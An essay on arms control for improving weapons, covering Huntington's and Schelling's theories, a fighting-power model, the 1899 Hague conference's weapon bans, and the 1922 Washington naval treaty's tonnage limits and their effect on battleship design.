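# Arms control for weapons that keep improving, from the interwar naval treaties to MIRVs and AI

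## What a limit on an improving weapon has to do

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict the weapons they hold, or how they build, test and deploy them. At The Hague in 1899, states banned a few new weapons outright. Between 1922 and 1936, in treaties signed at Washington and London, the leading naval powers capped the tonnage of their fleets, the size of their ships, or both. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the launchers of their long-range nuclear missiles, and later the warheads on them. Some researchers now propose a related cap on the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model.

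In each case, the technology kept improving after states limited it or, with AI, would keep improving under a limit. Designers learn to get more out of a ship of a given weight, a missile of a given size or a given amount of computing. A *quantitative limit* caps how many of a weapon, or how much of it, a state may have. A *qualitative limit* restricts the weapon's characteristics, such as its size, range, gun calibre or number of warheads. A quantitative limit alone leaves designers free to increase the power of each unit counted. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the limit.

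### The aims of arms control

The theory behind the nuclear treaties dates from about 1960. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most people before then thought of disarmament as separate from military policy, if not opposed to it. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, argued otherwise in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition of arms control, quoted in Doty's *Arms Control* (1991), covers every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

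Jervis uses surprise attack to explain the odd claim that enemies have military interests in common. When each side can destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first, a government that wants peace but believes war is coming has a reason to fire, because it expects the other side to fire if it doesn't. Both sides gain if neither can disarm the other this way.

Reducing the number of weapons is not one of the aims. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) noted that this kind of arms control need not involve literal disarmament. He added that weapons able to hit cities but not the enemy's missiles may be more stabilizing, since they give neither side an incentive to shoot first. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 journal article, left open whether armament levels would fall at all.

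A cap on an improving weapon can serve one aim of arms control and fail another. If the cap reduces spending, it makes preparing for war cheaper, whatever happens to the power of each weapon. The destruction in a war depends on the total power on both sides. The likelihood of war depends, on most accounts, on how the two forces compare and on whether either could win by striking first.

### The unit of account

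Whatever the aim, negotiators need something to count, such as a ton of warship, a launcher (the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile), a warhead, or an operation of computing. This is the treaty's *unit of account*, and they choose it partly for what the other side can see. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed the choice of launchers in SALT I, the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, partly to what each side could monitor. Satellite photographs show silos but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

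In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington gave two more reasons. States sign more readily when they can foresee how an agreement will affect the balance between them, which is easier with a narrow cap on one class of weapon. Governments can also control numbers, such as how many warships they build, far better than they can control the course of science.

Some treaties set limits in several units. New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty, limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 warheads, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. A treaty can also define a unit by convention. In the text of START I (1991) that Equipo Nizkor reproduces, a deployed land-based missile and its launcher together count as one.

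Some technologies have no obvious unit to count. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, argues that counting rules suit warheads and delivery systems, but that many newer capabilities, including AI, are hard to count and to inspect. She recommends that states restrain the most dangerous uses instead. Proposals to cap computing power are meant to give inspectors something in AI that they could count.

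### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

If negotiators mostly cap numbers, competition is likely to move to quality, which Huntington thought was a good thing. He wrote that a state can raise its military power quantitatively, by expanding its existing forces, or qualitatively, by replacing them with new and more effective ones. Most arms races mix the two, but he expected them to end differently depending on which dominates.

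In a race of numbers, the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead. The side about to fall behind for good has a motive to fight while it still can. The race also takes a growing share of national income, so governments stir up hostility to keep the public willing to pay, and in time continuing to pay for it may look worse than war.

Huntington compared a race in quality to "a series of hundred yard dashes", because each new weapon cuts the value of the old stock and puts the rivals back near the same starting line. Laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, so neither side stays ahead for long and the race drifts towards parity. Such a race need not cost more, because money moves from old weapons to new ones rather than from civilians to the military. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to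 under £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden battleships. Huntington's other example is weaker. He says spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09 with the arrival of HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, but the navy had not yet begun to build her in 1903–04.

His best case is the naval rivalry between Britain and France. The French navy had long been about two-thirds the size of the British navy. France began laying down ironclads in 1858, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or building to Britain's seven. Britain then used its larger industry to pull ahead, and by 1866 had nineteen to France's thirteen, close to the old 3:2 ratio. The lead changed hands twice, and the two countries did not fight.

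Huntington therefore concluded that an agreement limiting numbers pushes competition into quality and makes war less likely, while an agreement limiting innovation pushes competition into numbers and makes war more likely. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles, then under development, might be disastrous if the two powers responded by building more aircraft and bases.

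The record gives Huntington some support. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it added a table classifying the thirteen races on his list. Four of the six finished races classed as purely quantitative ended in war, compared with one of the six with a qualitative element. But four of those five races ended in the same war, the Second World War, and the table lists the Anglo-German naval race as fading out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany fought each other.

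In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), Richard Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, tested Huntington's thesis on the Cold War. He called a race quantitative if arms rose by at least 5 percent a year for three years and the rival responded in kind, and qualitative if new types of weapon replaced old ones about every five years. He found an intense quantitative race in 1949–53, a moderate one in 1961–68, and a growing emphasis on technology. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings gave Huntington qualified support, but this is weak evidence because the thaw in relations around 1970 would explain the friendlier polls just as well.

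Schelling's view was nearly the opposite of Huntington's. In a 1985 article, which Michael Krepon revisits in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), Schelling complained that negotiators had lost interest in the character of weapons and cared only about their numbers. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) lists the qualities Schelling thought they had neglected, including accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available per target. An increase in any of these makes it easier to destroy the other side's missiles before launch.

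Huntington asked whether the rivals were equal in power, while Schelling asked what their weapons could do to one another. Schelling seems right that equal forces are more dangerous when each can disarm the other, which means that Huntington's rule holds for some improvements and fails for others.

### Fighting power as a product

A little arithmetic makes the effect of improvement easier to follow. Let N be the number of units a treaty allows and q the quality of each, meaning the fighting power that one unit adds. Total fighting power K is then

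K = N × q

If q grows by a factor of g every year and N stays fixed, K grows by the same factor, reaching N × q × g^t after t years. To hold K constant, the parties would have to divide N by g every year.

Take a state with a cap of 100 units, each of quality 1, so that K starts at 100. The numbers are invented.

| Yearly growth factor g | Years for q to double | K after five years, N fixed at 100 | N that keeps K at 100 after five years |
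| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.03 | 23.4 | 116 | 86 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 249 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 24,300 | 0.4 |

If a weapon improves by 3 percent a year, a fixed cap works fairly well, and the parties can correct it at a conference every decade or so. At 20 percent, they would have to scrap three in five units within five years to hold K constant. If quality triples every year, the cap needed to do this falls below one unit in the fifth year, so a limit on numbers can no longer work.

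The parties would also need to know g in advance. If they expect 10 percent a year and write matching cuts into the treaty, but quality grows by 20 percent a year, K rises by about 55 percent in five years even if everyone complies.

The split between N and q depends on the unit the treaty counts. Suppose a state replaces 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 missiles that carry three warheads each. If the treaty counts launchers, N stays at 100 and q triples. If it counts warheads, N triples and the state is in breach. A better unit moves some of the improvement from q into N, which the treaty caps. No unit moves all of it, since the warheads can still become more accurate.

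The model is crude because it treats ten ships of quality 1 as equal to one ship of quality 10, although the single ship can be in only one place and one torpedo may sink it. It also combines range, accuracy, armour and readiness into one number, even though Schelling's main point was that only some of these make a crisis more dangerous.

### Keeping the ratio

Many treaties never aimed at K. Huntington observed that states in an arms race set their goals relative to a rival, nearly always as parity or superiority. Britain's old "two-power standard", for instance, called for a navy as strong as the next two put together. What the parties then care about is the ratio between sides A and B:

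R = (N of A × q of A) / (N of B × q of B)

If both sides improve at the same rate, g cancels out and R stays at the level the treaty set. Suppose the treaty allows A 100 units and B 60, and both improve by 20 percent a year. After five years A's fighting power is 249 and B's is 149, so the ratio is still five to three. A war would do more damage, though, because each side is about two and a half times as strong as before.

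If B instead improves by 35 percent a year while A stays at 20, B reaches 96 percent of A's power after four years and 108 percent after five, still with only 60 units. A ratio fixed in numbers therefore leaves the weaker side free to catch up through better design, or the stronger side free to pull away. Governments know this when they sign. Cameron recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which remained legal.

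Fast improvement can also stop states from agreeing on a ratio. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of the Anglo-French and US-Soviet races, points out that rapid innovation makes it hard to judge what force would balance a rival's. But it may also persuade both sides that the race is heading for deadlock, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

Even a steady ratio does not guarantee safety. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that once missiles carried several warheads each, whoever struck first could hope to overwhelm the other's silos even if both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads. In the model, R stays at exactly 1 throughout, yet war becomes more likely.

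### How states respond to a cap

A state that wants more fighting power than a cap seems to allow has three ways to get it.

A state can improve each unit, which raises capability per unit (q) while the number of units (N) stays at the limit. Navies did this with the ships the Washington treaty let them keep, and the superpowers did it by putting more warheads on the missiles SALT I let them keep.

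A state can also respond by *substitution*, shifting money and design effort from what a treaty limits to what it does not. A state's total power is the sum of N × q over every class of weapon it owns, and a treaty usually caps only one or two of the terms. If the state in the example stays at its 100 capped units but spends the savings on 50 units of an uncapped type with quality 0.6, it adds 30 to its total without breaking any rule. German delegates at The Hague in 1899 foresaw this problem. When Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets, they replied that the freeze would not stop Russia from building railways to its western border, which they feared more than extra Russian soldiers.

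A party can also raise N, the number of weapons, by cheating or leaving the treaty. Improvement makes both more tempting. Ten hidden weapons add 10 percent to a force capped at 100, but 25 percent if the parties have cut the cap to 40 to offset rising quality. Inspectors therefore have to miss fewer violations as the cap falls.

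## Banning new weapons outright at The Hague in 1899

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, gave the diplomats at his weekly reception in St Petersburg a circular calling for a conference on armaments. Writing for Tsar Nicholas II, he complained that states were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that a new discovery would soon make worthless. He told the British ambassador that the tsar was not asking for general disarmament. *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) likewise describes the aim as stopping further growth in armaments without changing the balance of power.

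A second circular followed in January 1899. Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, prints both, along with a free rendering of the debates; he was an American delegate and took the American side in them. Besides proposals on arbitration and the laws of war, Muraviev asked the powers to discuss

- holding their forces and military budgets at the present level for a fixed period;
- forbidding any new kind of firearm, any new explosive, and any powder stronger than those in use;
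- restricting the most powerful existing explosives, and forbidding the launching of projectiles from balloons;
- forbidding submarine torpedo boats, and building no more warships with rams.

The freeze on forces would have limited numbers, and the ban on new weapons would have limited quality.

Russia's motive seems to have been mostly money. According to EBSCO, its finance minister thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. A history quoted on Econlib names him as Count Witte and describes a poor country whose finances could take no more strain. 239 Days, a website on the period, points to the cost of re-equipping the army with modern rapid-fire field guns while Russia was also expanding in the Far East. These accounts are brief and second-hand, but the logic is sound, since a state that can't afford the next generation of weapons gains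 most from a ban on it. The Spectator thought Austria would benefit most from fixing armaments where they stood, but reported in January 1899 that even the Austrian press found the proposals impractical.

### The freeze on forces

The conference opened at The Hague in May 1899. Colonel Gilinsky, for Russia, proposed that for five years no state should raise its peacetime troop numbers or its army budget. For navies he proposed fixing budgets for three years. Each state would announce in advance the total tonnage it meant to build in that period, but not the types of ship. He left colonial troops out of the freeze, and later asked to count Russia's garrisons in Central Asia and on the Amur as colonial.

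General Gross von Schwarzhoff of Germany replied that his country was growing richer and that Germans regarded military service as a patriotic duty. His better argument was that the treaty would count soldiers, whose number was only one part of an army's strength. That strength also depended on their schooling and length of service, the training of reserves, the position of the army corps, fortresses and railways. Any state could greatly increase its strength without adding a soldier, he said, and its rivals would then need to be free to restore the balance in whatever way suited them. Gilinsky conceded that a state that could not move troops to its borders by rail needed a larger army. Germany also had a practical difficulty, because its army law already provided for growth until 1902 or 1903.

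Schwarzhoff was right that a cap on troops alone would encourage governments to substitute other forms of military strength. But in Holls's version, he says very little about the other half of the proposal, the cap on budgets. That cap would have covered much of his list, since training, fortresses and extra regiments all cost money. Railways were the main exception, because a government could pay for them out of civilian funds.

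The Spectator reported that the delegates sat stunned, and that the plan to limit armaments was understood to be dead. The sub-committee that examined it sided with Schwarzhoff, with only Gilinsky dissenting. Baron de Bildt, the delegate of Sweden and Norway, sympathized with the Russians but objected that Sweden was in the middle of replacing a two-century-old system that much of its army still followed. A freeze puts a state halfway through modernizing at a disadvantage to one that has just finished.

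The conference settled for a unanimous resolution that a limit on military burdens was "greatly to be desired". An entry in Oxford Public International Law calls the provision for a second conference the most practical result of the disagreement. The second conference met in 1907, reaffirmed the resolution and observed that military spending had risen considerably since 1899.

### What counts as a new weapon

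The bans on new weapons fared little better. Captain William Crozier, the American military expert, told the committee early on that his government did not think limits on military invention would help world peace and would not generally support them. Most of the great powers voted in line with this position.

| Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No powders stronger than those in use | Unanimous rejection |
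| No mining shells for field artillery | Lost by 11 votes to 10 |
| No new high explosives | Lost by 12 votes to 9 |
| No field guns better than the best in use anywhere | No votes in favour; Russia and Bulgaria abstained |
| No change in the type of rifle | No agreement on wording |
| No automatic rifles | 9 for, 6 against, 6 abstaining; left for further study |
| Naval guns of at most 17 inches and armour of at most 14 inches, for five years | Almost every government refused |
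| No new warships with rams | Most governments willing if all agreed; four refused |

Crozier pointed out that a stronger powder might also be cheaper to use. A charge drives a bullet harder if it gives off more gas or burns hotter. A new powder that produced more gas at a lower temperature could therefore be more powerful than any in service and still wear out the barrel more slowly. The proposed ban was meant to save money, but it would have forbidden such a powder.

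Russia's proposal on field guns would have let states with older guns buy the best already in service anywhere, after which all states would stop upgrading. That would have suited a state that could afford one more round of spending but not an endless series. Even so, Russia abstained in the vote on its own proposal.

For rifles, the Russians did not want to let any army catch up. They argued that every army now had substantially the same weapon, so this was a good moment to stop. They added that states could still improve their existing type, and the delegates immediately began discussing what a "type" was. The ban would stop nothing if an improved rifle always counted as the same type, but it would prevent armies from even correcting faults if every change made a new one. The delegates sought a compromise by fixing figures such as the bullet's weight and muzzle velocity, and by limiting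 the ban to a set period, but they could not agree. Fixed figures would have raised a smaller version of Schwarzhoff's problem, because a designer held to a given velocity and weight can still improve the sights or the rate of fire.

But the vote on automatic rifles showed that a definition would not have been enough. These rifles were a recognizable class of weapon that no state had yet adopted, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states may find it easier to give up weapons on which their armed forces do not yet rely. Yet Russia was the only great power to vote for the ban. The others could see how valuable the weapon would be, and Germany, Britain, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States voted against the ban, while France abstained.

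The delegates put off a Russian request to ban new weapons based on electricity or chemistry. A proposed ban on submarines also failed. Newspapers had reported in January that France was building six.

### Balloons

The conference's Final Act, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists three declarations on weapons. States that signed them gave up launching projectiles from balloons "or by other similar new methods", using projectiles whose only object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and using bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body.

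The sub-committee had first voted to ban attacks from balloons permanently. Crozier persuaded the full committee to limit the ban to five years. He argued that projectiles from the balloons of the time could not be aimed, so they might hit people uninvolved in the fighting without any military gain. He added that new inventions might change that, and the states would then want to reconsider.

The ban lapsed, and the second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight. The delegates also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". Lamberth and Scharre argue that the delegates misjudged how aircraft would develop when they limited this rule to "undefended" towns, because they did not foresee how weak defences against bombers would be. Aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. At the start of the Second, Britain and Germany avoided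 bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

### Gas

The United States cast the only vote against the gas declaration, and Britain made its own vote depend on unanimity. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, had the committee record his reasons. He argued that no navy or army yet had a working gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether gas would be decisive or needlessly cruel. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and that it was illogical to object to choking men with gas while allowing a torpedo to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred men.

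Mahan was right about the ignorance, and Germany later exploited the wording. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recounts how France used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant, which had no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions, but the gas liquefied in the cold. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured some 6,000 French soldiers. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles. The canisters were not projectiles, but the shells Germany had already fired were. Britain also released chlorine within months.

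States tried again with the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, which Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted on condition that it would cease to bind them if another state broke it. According to Lamberth and Scharre, only pariah states have used chemical weapons since then, and only occasionally. The ban has held much better since armies learned firsthand what gas could do.

### Expanding bullets

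The expanding bullet divided the committee more sharply than any other weapon. Britain had recently adopted a rifle of about 8 millimetres calibre that fired a bullet fully encased in hard metal, and General Sir John Ardagh complained that this bullet passed through men without stopping them. He said that in one of Britain's small wars in India, a man hit five times had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, had therefore produced a bullet with a little of its lead core exposed at the tip, so that it spread on impact.

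Crozier, who said his own country was content with its fully jacketed bullet, thought the proposed ban was wrong to target a method of construction, a jacket that leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. Designers who wanted a heavier blow could comply by making the jacket too thin to matter, or by shaping the bullet to tumble in the body, which might be crueller. He proposed instead to ban any bullet that did more than was necessary to put a man out of action. His opponents reasonably found this too vague, since Britain already maintained that its bullets did no more than was necessary. The committee kept the narrow wording by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against, and the conference never voted on Crozier's version.

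This narrow, technical ban has been the most durable of the three. Armies have broadly kept to it, even though police forces now commonly use expanding bullets because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, they are less likely to pass through their target and hit a bystander. One reason may be that, as the Dutch delegate Jonkheer van Karnebeek told the British in private, the ban would apply only in wars between states that had accepted it, so Britain could still use whatever bullets it liked in its colonial campaigns. He added that Dutch troops in such wars preferred full-jacketed bullets anyway, because they went through jungle and stockades.

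### Does low military value explain which bans last?

Scharre and Lamberth explain the mixed record of weapons bans by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". They add practical conditions, such as how clear the rule is, whether states can check on one another and how many must agree. They draw on the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness perhaps the most important factor. On this view, a ban should last when it targets a particular effect that armies can do without.

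The theory risks being circular, because it's easy to decide afterwards that a weapon states gave up was never worth much. The delegates' own views in 1899 are a fairer test, and the theory does poorly on it. Crozier thought balloons nearly useless, yet the balloon ban failed, while the ban on expanding bullets held even though the British considered them essential. Mahan said nobody could know how useful gas would be.

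The theory holds up better if the test is whether the banned thing would *become* more valuable as technology improved. The balloon declaration covered a way of delivering explosives, and aircraft soon made attack from the air far more useful than it had been in 1899. The other declaration banned bullets that caused worse wounds. Once a soldier is out of the fight, a worse wound gains his enemy very little, however good rifles become.

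States had already given up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Scharre and Lamberth note that armies now routinely fire tracer rounds and small grenades that break the letter of that rule, but have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside the body. The objection to that injury has outlasted the weight limit. The modern ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power.

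A weapon's low value did not guarantee a ban, however. Most governments at The Hague were willing to stop building warships with rams, which suggests that they placed little value on rams. But they would agree only if every government did, and the proposal failed when Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, and Sweden and Norway declined.

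## Capping tonnage and ship size in the Washington treaty of 1922

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by reading from Muraviev's circular and recalling the failure at The Hague. In the speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that rules about how to compete would fail too, because each country's building programme led a rival to start its own. He wanted the naval powers to stop building *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers, the strongest warships of the time) for at least ten years.

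Hughes had advantages that Muraviev had lacked. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy owned most of the world's naval power, and all five wanted to spend less. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) puts finance first among their motives, since France and Italy had war damage to repair and the United States had fallen into recession. Hughes was also asking admirals to stop buying a weapon they knew well, whereas the Russians had asked them to give up inventions whose value nobody could judge.

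### Tonnage as the measure

Hughes told the conference, on his naval experts' advice, that capital ship tonnage could fairly measure the relative strength of navies. Tonnage is a sensible proxy because guns, armour and engines are all heavy, so a designer who wants more of one must accept less of another or build a bigger ship.

Rivals can also estimate a ship's tonnage. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so its length, beam and draught (its depth below the waterline) give a rough figure. The treaty required each party to report these dimensions for every new capital ship and carrier, but provided for no inspections. On a hull 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, an extra foot of draught adds roughly 1,500 tons. Outsiders can't easily check the draught, and Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, estimates that a navy could hide an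 excess of perhaps 30 percent before it became obvious.

Hughes based the ratio between the fleets on the ships each country already had. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), he said that, counting the finished part of ships under construction, Japan had nearer to 50 percent of American strength than the 60 percent he was offering. He warned that a ratio based on each country's needs would lead back to competitive building. The Japanese had calculated that they needed 70 percent of American or British strength to win in the western Pacific. They accepted 60 percent in return for a ban on new American and British bases in most of that region. Naval Gazing points out that Japan, with an economy 18 percent the size of America's, would have done much worse in an unlimited race.

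The hardest bargaining over a single ship concerned quality, which tonnage totals did not measure. Hughes's first plan left each of the three main powers with one battleship designed after Jutland, the Anglo-German battle of 1916. Japan refused to scrap a second, *Mutsu*, which it had just completed, partly with donations from schoolchildren. In the compromise, Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States finished two similar ships, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Japan would then have two post-Jutland ships, and the United States and Britain would have three each.

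### The terms

*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HM Stationery Office, 1924) sets a long-term tonnage total for each fleet and lists the ships each power could keep in the meantime.

| Power | Capital-ship total (tons) | Tonnage kept in the meantime | 35,000-ton ships the total allows | Carrier total (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 525,850 | 15 | 135,000 |
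| British Empire | 525,000 | 558,950 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 (metric) | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 (metric) | 5 | 60,000 |

The American and British figures for tonnage kept include the two new ships that each country could complete and exclude the older ones it would scrap in exchange. Britain kept more than its eventual total because many of its ships were older. The fleets would therefore reach the 5:5:3 ratio only later, and until then Japan would have about 57 percent of American tonnage.

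The parties combined these quantitative limits with qualitative ones. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. HMS *Hood*, the largest ship on the list, exceeded the size limit at 41,200 tons, as The Spectator (1921) noted when Hughes first proposed it. An aircraft carrier could weigh at most 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. Carriers could carry no gun above 8 inches and at most ten guns above 6 inches (eight on the larger carriers), which prevented the parties from building a battleship with a flight deck.

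Warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The parties did not limit the total tonnage of these smaller ships, and navies soon competed to build cruisers at exactly those limits.

The building holiday ran until November 1931. Britain's two new ships were exempt, and France and Italy could each lay down one ship in 1927 and another in 1929, although Naval Gazing says neither country did. After the holiday, a power could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and could start work on the replacement three years earlier. Tables in the treaty listed the ships that each of the three largest powers would lay down, complete and scrap every year until 1942. By then Britain would have fifteen ships, all new, and would have scrapped the two exempt ships at the age of seventeen. The naval powers never followed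 this schedule, because they extended the holiday by five years at London in 1930.

Under the treaty, the United States scrapped fifteen old battleships at once, along with thirteen unfinished capital ships. Britain gave up twenty existing ships, including *Dreadnought*, and four more that it was building or planning. Japan gave up ten old ships, six unfinished ones and plans for another eight. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), a naval officer's assessment, described Hughes's original proposal as destroying over half of the three powers' capital-ship tonnage, built or building.

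A party could dispose of a ship by sinking it permanently, breaking it up or converting it into a target. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and other fighting equipment, as well as either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines. It then had another year to finish disposing of the ship.

Some of the scrapping would have happened without the treaty. In the comments on its post, Naval Gazing notes that the British had put *Dreadnought* into reserve before the war ended and lacked the men and money to run all their ships. A reader replies that Britain would not have scrapped nearly so many without the treaty, and that its acceptance of equality with the United States mattered more. The unfinished ships are better evidence that the treaty had an effect, since governments had already spent large sums on them, though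 the same reader doubts that Congress would have paid for a race.

The parties also expected technology to change. They agreed to meet after eight years to consider amendments in view of "possible technical and scientific developments", and any party could also request a conference if its security changed. The treaty would run at least until the end of 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it.

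### Defining a ton

A ship's weight changes as it burns oil and fires shells, so the delegates had to decide how much of its load to count. One option was to include a fraction of its fuel, water and ammunition, but the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have to give up guns or armour to carry the oil it needed.

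The delegates therefore invented *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship complete, fully manned, engined and ready for sea, with the ammunition, food, fresh water and other stores it would carry in war, but without fuel or reserve feed water, the spare water for its boilers. No ship went to sea in that condition. A ton meant 2,240 pounds. American ships were still at some disadvantage, because their larger fuel tanks made their hulls heavier even when the tanks were empty.

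The definition left some room for interpretation. In parliamentary answers in Hansard (1931), the British Admiralty said it allowed 320 pounds for each sailor and his belongings, and its usual number of rounds for each gun. It did not know what other navies allowed for either, or how many days' food they counted. Such differences were small. A 16-inch shell weighs about a ton, so counting 80 rounds instead of 100 for each of nine guns would save about 180 tons, or half a percent of the limit.

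Leaving out water saved more tonnage. Some battleships had compartments along the hull that the crew could flood to absorb a torpedo's explosion. Navies kept these dry most of the time so that the water did not count, which Naval Gazing describes as one of the better dodges. Tonnage figures for the existing fleets were also inconsistent, because completed ships kept the tonnage their own government had calculated under its own system.

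### More ship for the same weight

Designers working to a weight limit could save tons by changing the layout of the armour. Under the "all or nothing" scheme, which the US Navy had introduced before the war, they put the thickest armour around the magazines, engines and gun positions and left most of the rest of the ship unarmoured. Medium armour at the ends had added weight without stopping heavy shells. A shorter protected section could have thicker armour for the same weight, so the British put all three of HMS *Nelson*'s main turrets ahead of the bridge.

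Sloping the side armour also helped. A shell falling at 20 degrees below the horizontal must cut through 14 / cos 20°, or 14.9 inches, of steel to pass through a vertical plate 14 inches thick. If the plate leans outward at the top by 18 degrees, the shell must cut through 14 / cos 38°, or 17.8 inches, which is almost a fifth more. However, a sloped plate has to be longer to cover the same height.

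Engines improved faster than armour. Steam at higher pressure and temperature yields more power per pound, and gearing allows small, fast turbines to drive large, slow propellers. When Britain rebuilt the battleship *Warspite* in the mid-1930s, new machinery saved about 1,500 tons, which the designers used mainly for thicker deck armour. Welding saved weight in the hull because welded plates can meet edge to edge, without the overlaps or joining strips that riveted plates need. Germany, building under a separate limit in the Versailles treaty, adopted welding early and on a large scale.

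Navies could also improve their old ships. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allows up to 3,000 additional tons on each retained ship for defence against air and submarine attack. Navies could add deck armour or fit bulges, hollow structures outside the hull that set off a torpedo away from the hull itself. With exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship, they could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns.

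Defence against aircraft was hard to separate from fighting power. A shell fired from long range comes down steeply and hits the deck, so armour against bombs also protected a ship in a gun battle. The delegates seem not to have realized this. Navies also wanted to tilt their guns higher to shoot farther. The United States at first read the clause as forbidding this, but Britain did not, and the Americans eventually adopted the British reading. A strict reading would also have ruled out new engines, which do nothing to stop a bomb, but navies installed them anyway.

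### HMS *Nelson* and USS *North Carolina*

The 35,000-ton cap made *Nelson* much slower than the four battlecruisers Britain had ordered before the conference. Those ships were to displace about 48,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns, side armour up to 14 inches thick and a speed of about 32 knots. To fit similar guns and armour within the cap, the designers gave *Nelson* much less engine power, which limited its speed to 23 knots.

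The United States designed *North Carolina* in the mid-1930s to the same 35,000-ton ceiling and named her after one of the unfinished ships it had scrapped. She is a good comparison because she carried the same number of guns of the same calibre. The figures below are approximate, and published sources differ slightly on the weights.

| | HMS *Nelson* | USS *North Carolina* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered service | 1927 | 1941 |
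| Actual standard displacement | 33,500 tons | 36,600 tons |
| Fully loaded | 38,000 tons | 45,000 tons |
| Main guns | nine 16-inch | nine 16-inch |
| Engine power | 45,000 horsepower | 121,000 horsepower |
| Speed | 23 knots | 28 knots |
| Thickest side armour | 14 inches | 12 inches |
| Main armoured deck over magazines | 6¼ inches | 5 inches |
| Main armoured deck over engines | 3¾ inches | 5 inches |

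*North Carolina* had two and a half times *Nelson*'s engine power and recovered more than half of the speed Britain had given up. She also had many more guns that could fire at aircraft. But she was about 9 percent heavier than *Nelson*, and 1,600 tons over the limit her designers had worked to. According to Naval Gazing, nearly all the treaty battleships were overweight because navies commissioned them after the treaties had lapsed.

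Some of *North Carolina*'s extra speed also came from thinner side armour. The designers had first planned for 14-inch guns and protection against 14-inch shells. They switched to 16-inch guns after Japan rejected a lower calibre limit, but it was too late to thicken the armour to match. In a gun duel, *Nelson*'s magazines would have been better protected, but *North Carolina* could choose the range or leave. It could also keep up with aircraft carriers much better.

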